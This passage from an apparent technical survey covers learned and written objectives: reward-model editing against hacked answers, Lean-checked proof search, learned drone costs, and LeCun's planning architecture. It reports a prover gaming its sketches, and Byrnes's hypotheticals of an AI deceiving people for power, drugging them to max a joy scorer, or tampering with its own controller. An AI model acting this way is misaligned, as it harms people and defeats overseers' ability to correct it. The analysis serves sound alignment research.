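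*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked" to include a flaw that a careless judge might overlook, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. Lawyers and law students helped prepare the legal examples, in which the two answers were almost equal in length. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

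These averages combine very different results for different types of flaw. One model with 3 billion weights always recognized one kind of broken reasoning, but when the flaw was a missing caveat, it picked the good answer only 21% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 20 billion weights scored 79.9% overall, while one with 3 billion scored 82.8%.

HARVE edits the reward head without retraining the network. For each flaw that a model handles badly, it takes the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer and averages the difference between the two answers' activations to get a direction associated with the flaw. It then takes the part of the reward head that points in that direction, multiplies it by a strength α, and subtracts the result from the head.

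Suppose there are only two activations and the reward head is (3, 4). A good answer has activations (1, 2) and its hacked version has (4, 2), so they differ only in the first number.

| Reward head | Good answer | Hacked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 4) | 11 | 20 |
| α = 1: (0, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| α = 1.25: (−0.75, 4) | 7.25 | 5 |

When α is 1, the first activation no longer counts and the answers tie. When α is higher, the activation counts against an answer. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight models, so every edit turned a reward into a penalty.

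A penalty can also reverse correct verdicts. Suppose the first activation partly reflects polished writing. A good, polished answer with activations of (5, 3) originally beats a plainer, weaker one with (1, 2.5) 27 to 13. With α = 1.25, the better answer loses 8.25 to 9.25.

Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on new examples of the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than with the better of two retraining methods. The edit needed only about 20 training pairs for each flaw. On the other flaws, accuracy rose in five models and fell by up to 1.9 points in three.

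The effects on a separate test of reward models were harder to predict. After the edit, the 3-billion-weight model that had overlooked missing caveats improved from 32% to 64% on chat and from 26% to 47% on code, but fell from 36% to 29% on maths. Liu and colleagues also took this test into account when choosing α, so its results aren't fully independent evidence that the edit preserves a model's other abilities.

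The engineers then tried to describe what the edit removes. A preference for polished style, the obvious guess, does not explain the effect on its own. The directions overlapped with one that tracked style and elaboration, but removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole directions raised it by 16.7. The engineers could therefore make a useful change to the objective without being able to describe adequately what they had changed.

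The method also needs examples of a flaw in order to correct it, much as KataGo's developers needed positions with rings. Liu and colleagues tested the edited models only on fixed sets of answers. They did not run a search or train a language model against these models.

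## Designs that write part of the objective down

HARVE's edits improved several reward models, but nobody could adequately describe what the edits had removed. Programmers can read a scoring rule they wrote and work out what a change to it will do. They can write the whole objective this way for only a few tasks, so several designs put part of it in code and use networks for the rest. Mathematical proof suits this approach best, because a program can decide whether a finished proof is correct.

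### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A proof consists of small steps called tactics. Lean runs each tactic and lists the goals that remain, and the proof is complete when none are left. For example, a proof that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n might start with a tactic that splits the problem into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n.

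AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, looks for such proofs with a search adapted from AlphaZero's. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open system that follows AlphaProof's search closely. A network proposes tactics, Lean runs them immediately, and the code discards any that are invalid. The search needs only one working tactic for each goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into several, the search has to prove them all.

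The reward for a proof is −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree. Suppose the first tactic creates two goals that take 3 and 5 further steps. The depth is 6, so the reward is −6. If the same nine steps were in a single line, the reward would be −9. The value network predicts this reward for unfinished proofs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a value near 0 means the proof is nearly complete, and a large negative value means it is still far from complete or the search may have reached a dead end.

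This is a forecasting evaluator, like AlphaZero's value network. But AlphaZero has to play its moves long before checkmate, so it acts on forecasts, while a prover commits to nothing until it has a complete proof. A bad forecast can make the prover spend hours on a dead end or run out of time before it tries the right tactic. It can't make a false proof pass. A search through a million partial proofs will find some that the network badly overrates, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but Lean will not accept them as proofs. (This assumes that Lean's own checking code is sound and that nobody has slipped a false assumption into the file.)

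*VERITAS* (2026) describes another prover that divides the work in the same way. A critic steers the search by giving each partial proof a value between 0 and 1, and the search ends when Lean accepts a candidate. If Lean rejects a candidate but confirms the steps before the first error, the code keeps those steps as a new starting point.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines AlphaProof with language models. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A language model writes an incomplete proof, or sketch, with "sorry" in place of each missing part. Lean accepts "sorry" in a sketch, but the final proof must not contain it.

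Lean's final check returns only pass or fail, so it can't rank incomplete sketches by how promising they are. Nexus therefore has other language models compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The code converts their judgments into Elo ratings, and these influence which sketches the system develops further.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of problems that Nexus had failed to solve, and some were worthless. The system had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when explicitly told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the system had made up but described as established results. Nexus returned nothing for these problems because the sketches still had gaps when Lean checked them. A search for condolence letters, which has no such check, would have returned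 its highest-rated draft, whatever was wrong with it.

A simpler version of Nexus, without AlphaProof or the raters, also solved all nine problems, though it cost more on the harder ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues made this comparison only on problems the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how the two versions compare on other problems. On these nine, the learned ratings affected the cost of finding a proof but not whether the system found one.

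### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem in the file. It can't check that this is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

Two of the Erdős problems used the word "density" ambiguously. Density describes the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, which mathematicians compute among the numbers up to N as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles toward one value. These sets have no "natural density", but they do have a "lower density" and an "upper density", the lowest and highest levels that the share keeps approaching. Nexus first found proofs for versions that used natural density. Mathematicians then changed one problem to lower density and the other to upper density, and Nexus solved the corrected versions too.

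In another case, Nexus proved a result about real-valued functions for a problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green then explained that the intended question was about complex-valued functions. Lean made no mistake in any of these cases.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also had a language model translate 492 open questions about number sequences into Lean. To catch bad translations, they required Nexus to first prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of its sequence. A wrong definition can still pass this test. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if each term is double the last, but with 31 if the nth term is the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining n points on its edge with straight lines. People therefore reviewed the results by hand and counted 44 proofs of correctly translated conjectures that nobody had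 proved before.

Users of Nexus can leave part of a statement blank for the system to fill in. In one Erdős problem, the blank stood for the answer, true or false. In a problem about an optimization algorithm, it stood for the schedule of step sizes, and Nexus found a new schedule and proved that it works. The risk is that if a system could fill the blank with any expression, it could copy the question into it and then easily prove that the question is true exactly when the question is true.

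An inspector can read the objective of a proof search in the Lean file and change it by editing the theorem. The inspector still has to compare the formal statement with the informal question, which may take an expert but doesn't require understanding a network. *VALG* (2026) points out that provers generally take the formal target as fixed and don't decide whether a revised statement still answers the original research question. The Decoder reports that the Nexus researchers suggest using formal checking to select which proofs deserve human review.

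### A written solver with a learned cost

Drone flight has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Engineers have long controlled machines with model predictive control (MPC), in which code plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. The code uses equations for how the machine moves and looks for the plan with the lowest cost. People usually write the cost by hand, for example as the squared distance from a path planned in advance. This works badly when a racing drone flies at its physical limits, because following that path closely may no longer be a good way to win.

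Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, kept the solver and the equations of motion but had a network supply the cost. At every moment, the network receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates. It returns the coefficients q and p in

cost = Σ over k and i of [ q(k,i) · z(k,i)² + p(k,i) · z(k,i) ]

Here z(k,i) is the i-th quantity, such as a velocity or a control input, at step k of the plan. Taken alone, each quantity has its lowest cost at z = −p/(2q). If z is vertical velocity, with q = 2 and p = 12, the cost is lowest at −3, a descent of 3 metres per second. If the network raises p to 24, the cost is lowest at −6. The solver minimises all the terms together, within the drone's physical limits.

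The solver is differentiable, meaning code can calculate how a small change in any coefficient would change the chosen action. Training uses this to adjust the network. The training signal comes from a written reward of 10 points for passing a gate, another 10 for finishing and −10 for a crash. At other times, the drone earns points for getting closer to the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. As in CoinRun, a critic guides the training but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards.

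The reward is written down, but in flight the drone chooses its plan by minimizing the learned cost instead. An engineer who stops the program at any instant can read that cost in full and calculate which plan minimizes it. But the formula doesn't show why the network produced those coefficients, or which ones it will produce a moment later, when the drone has passed a gate. If the state had 10 quantities and the controls 4, a two-step plan would need 56 coefficients, and the system can produce a new set 50 times a second.

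Romero and colleagues compared the system with a network that chose actions directly and with ordinary MPC following a time-optimal path. They started the drones from a wider range of positions than in training. In a separate test, they added a gust of wind with a force 1.5 times the drone's weight.

| Successful flights in simulation | Network only | Ordinary MPC | Actor-Critic MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
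| Horizontal track | 74.8% | 64.9% | 90.4% |
| Vertical track | 53.6% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| Vertical track with wind | 6.5% | 0% | 83.3% |

Ordinary MPC did best on the vertical track without wind partly because it cut its thrust and let the drone fall, which was safer but less than half as fast. On a difficult real-world track, Actor-Critic MPC and the network-only system had almost the same lap time (5.40 and 5.39 seconds) and success rate (87.5% and 85.7%). Actor-Critic MPC took about 11.5 hours to train, compared with 21 minutes for the network-only system.

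Romero and colleagues attribute the added robustness to the equations of motion inside the controller. The results are good evidence for writing down the physics, but they don't test whether a readable cost function helps anyone predict or correct the drone's behaviour. Programmers can set a maximum thrust that the solver will always respect, but this solver doesn't support limits on the state, such as a maximum altitude.

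The researchers examined how the learned cost relates to the critic. In theory, the cost at the end of a short plan should account for everything that happens later, which is what a value network estimates. They trained a drone to hover and collected 524,288 samples of the final cost coefficients, along with the slope and curvature of the critic's output. A linear probe could predict the coefficients accurately from the slope and curvature, but it failed on random data. The two networks therefore agreed closely, unlike the actor and critic in CoinRun, though this was a simple task whose reward had the same quadratic form as the cost. They did not report the same test for racing.

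### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed a much more ambitious division between written and learned parts in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. By February 2026, he had launched a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to work on the learned world models that the design needs, according to Swiss Business School's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026).

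In the design, a perception network encodes the current situation. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible action, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. One part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, plays the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives, and the paper calls it "immutable, non trainable". The other part is a trainable critic, a network that forecasts future intrinsic cost.

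LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, divides the cost differently, into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrails are fixed terms that apply to every state along the way. For a plan that leads through states s₁ to s_T, this amounts to

total cost = task(s_T) + Σ over t of guardrail(s_t)

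According to the slides, guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". LeCun contrasts this with language models, which he considers uncontrollable because they write one token after another without planning. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but models that reason at length often correct their errors.

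In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says an intelligent machine needs one component that searches for solutions and another that checks whether a proposed solution is good. He notes that a system can check programs and proofs by running them, but that a person has to judge most of a language model's answers.

Suppose the robot clearing a kitchen table has a task cost of 1 for each dish left on it, and a guardrail cost of 5 for moving its arm within 20 centimetres of a person. If the code simply adds the costs, a plan that brushes past someone to collect six more dishes has a total cost one point lower than a plan that leaves those dishes. Programmers can prevent this by rejecting every plan that triggers the guardrail. An inspector can see in the code which rule applies and can change that rule.

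But the guardrail applies to a predicted state. If the world model wrongly predicts that a child will stand still, the guardrail adds no penalty to the planned movement, and the arm may still hit the child. LeCun also argues in the interview that search should take place in an abstract representation, not in language. The predicted state is then a vector of unlabelled numbers, as in MuZero, and code cannot measure 20 centimetres in it directly. A network would have to extract the distance first, and the guardrail would depend on that network's accuracy.

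In the same slides, LeCun lists several of these difficulties as open problems, including how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is unreliable. He expects developers to solve the alignment problem by trial and error in isolated test systems. He compares designing objectives for machines to making laws, which people have long done for other people and organizations.

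### What would go into the fixed cost

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost. He thought the architecture might lead to a controllable AI if someone solved this problem.

Some terms are easy to write but could have dangerous consequences. LeCun's paper suggests a hunger term, which code could compute from the battery level. An AI that minimizes hunger, and predicts that people may not recharge it, has a reason to gain control over its power supply, perhaps by deceiving them. An AI that avoids pain has a reason to make people unable to cause it. Byrnes expects the same difficulty with many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, because power and resources help with almost anything. An inspector could fully understand the battery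 rule and still not foresee the plans a capable search would find to satisfy it.

Other terms are hard to write down at all. The paper proposes that the AI should feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans and bad when it perceives their pain. Byrnes had to guess how this might work in practice, and imagined people watching video from the robot's cameras and rating each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost.

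Freezing the weights stops the network from changing, which makes it easier to study, but engineers still can't read what it rewards. The network would be a defining evaluator, since the code contains no other definition of joy. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it continually. The network's scores for company, joy and praise might all be at their highest, and it might register no pain. In another example, the AI edits films of happy people and finds that certain textures sharply raise the network's score. Byrnes notes that the AI would not necessarily carry out the heroin plan, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to believe it won't happen.

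In this design, the frozen network has to score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic has to forecast the cost of plans unlike anything the AI has done. The planner makes both tasks harder because it selects plans with low predicted cost, including those whose predicted cost is low only because one of the networks is wrong. The adversary that beat KataGo exploited errors of this kind in a game with clear rules. In a proof search, Lean would catch such an error before anyone used the result, but a household robot has no equivalent check between choosing a plan and acting on it.

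Byrnes and LeCun disagree more about how hard the remaining problem is than about the architecture. LeCun treats choosing objectives as an engineering task that developers can improve step by step. Byrnes thinks work on such an AI should stop until somebody has solved the problem, because errors in a very capable system could be hard to correct afterwards. Experience with reward models supports Byrnes on one point, since training against a fixed learned score has repeatedly produced high scores without good results. However, those systems were far less capable than the AI that Byrnes and LeCun have in mind.

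### A proposed repair

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposed changes to the design in reply to Byrnes. (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for the layered version of his world model.) The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much the social and self-serving terms of the cost usually contribute to a decision. Self-serving terms, such as saving power, would normally dominate when the robot plans how to open a cupboard, while social terms would dominate when it plans its day. If a plan for the day relied unusually heavily on self-serving terms, the controller would make the system reconsider.

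This proposal makes good use of the written structure. Code can separate each term's contribution only because the cost is a sum of known terms. An inspector can also see when social terms that usually supply 70% of the reason for a daily plan supply only 10% today. But Byrnes's heroin example would probably pass that check, since its high score comes from the social terms. The controller might still notice that the situation was unusual, which is another trigger in the proposal.

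The reply describes the modified design as "not provably safe". The controller could fail unexpectedly, or the robot could tamper with it, though a robot able to do that could also tamper with the supposedly immutable cost.

A second suggestion is to add many trained critics that check whether a plan meets human standards in science, ethics, psychology and other subjects. According to the reply, people disagree about these standards, and networks probably can't learn them from examples alone. Byrnes answered that even if only one person's opinions mattered, it would still be unclear what code to write. In a later post, the same critic of Byrnes proposed training the system on a language model's outputs. Each addition puts another learned evaluator into the cost function, and inspectors would have to test that evaluator too.

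### Giving the search a new target

In a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that engineers "retarget the search", using a learned search instead of avoiding it. The proposal assumes that training produces a general search inside the network that can pursue different targets. It also assumes that the network has an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Engineers would find both and connect the search to that concept. Wentworth expected that in practice they would have to compose the target from the network's concepts and repeat the change during training.

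Engineers already know where an external search runs and where it receives its scores, so they can replace the evaluator with a line of code. But the other learned parts may still reflect the old target.

| Design | Where a new target goes | What may still reflect the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | the theorem in the Lean file | preferences learned from other theorems |
| AlphaZero | the code that scores finished games | the prior and the value network |
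| MuZero | the rewards in new training games | the prior, the value network and the world model |
| Actor-Critic MPC | the training reward, or a handwritten cost | the cost network, unless code replaces it |
| LeCun's architecture | the task objective | the critic and the details the world model keeps |

Proof search comes closest to what Wentworth wanted, because each theorem is a new target and the network has trained on many theorems. Even so, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* lists further training on the problem at hand as one of AlphaProof's two core ideas.

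AlphaZero would be harder to retarget. Suppose engineers want it to lose convincingly to a child, so they reverse the scores for winning and losing. The value network still forecasts games in which both sides try to win, so reversing its output gives only a rough guide. The prior also still gives blunders a low probability. If there are only two moves, a blunder with a prior of 1% and an alternative with 99%, and both score 0, the selection rule from the earlier example first tries the blunder after about a hundred simulations. Most positions deeper in the tree get far fewer visits than that, so the search would miss many ways to lose. Engineers could give every move the same prior, but the search would then spread its visits over many more moves.

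MuZero's world model may be unsuitable for a new objective. The robot vacuum cleaner from the earlier example could plan well even though the clock in its model ran backwards. If its owner wants the cleaning finished by noon, that model is useless, however carefully engineers write the new score. They would have to retrain the model on data in which the time matters.

The equations of motion in Actor-Critic MPC don't have this problem, because they describe the drone and not the race. An engineer could replace the learned cost with a handwritten one and immediately use the same solver, but this would discard everything the network had learned about racing and leave something close to ordinary MPC. Romero and colleagues retrained their system from scratch for every new task.

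LeCun's architecture is meant to accept new targets, and its world model learns to predict the world without reference to any one score. The model also learns to leave out details it can't predict, and nobody chooses those details individually. An engineer who wants to add the target "do what the user intends" has to find out whether the model represents the user's intentions at all and, if it does, which numbers represent them. The obvious method is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, but that would put a network like the one Byrnes described back into the cost function.
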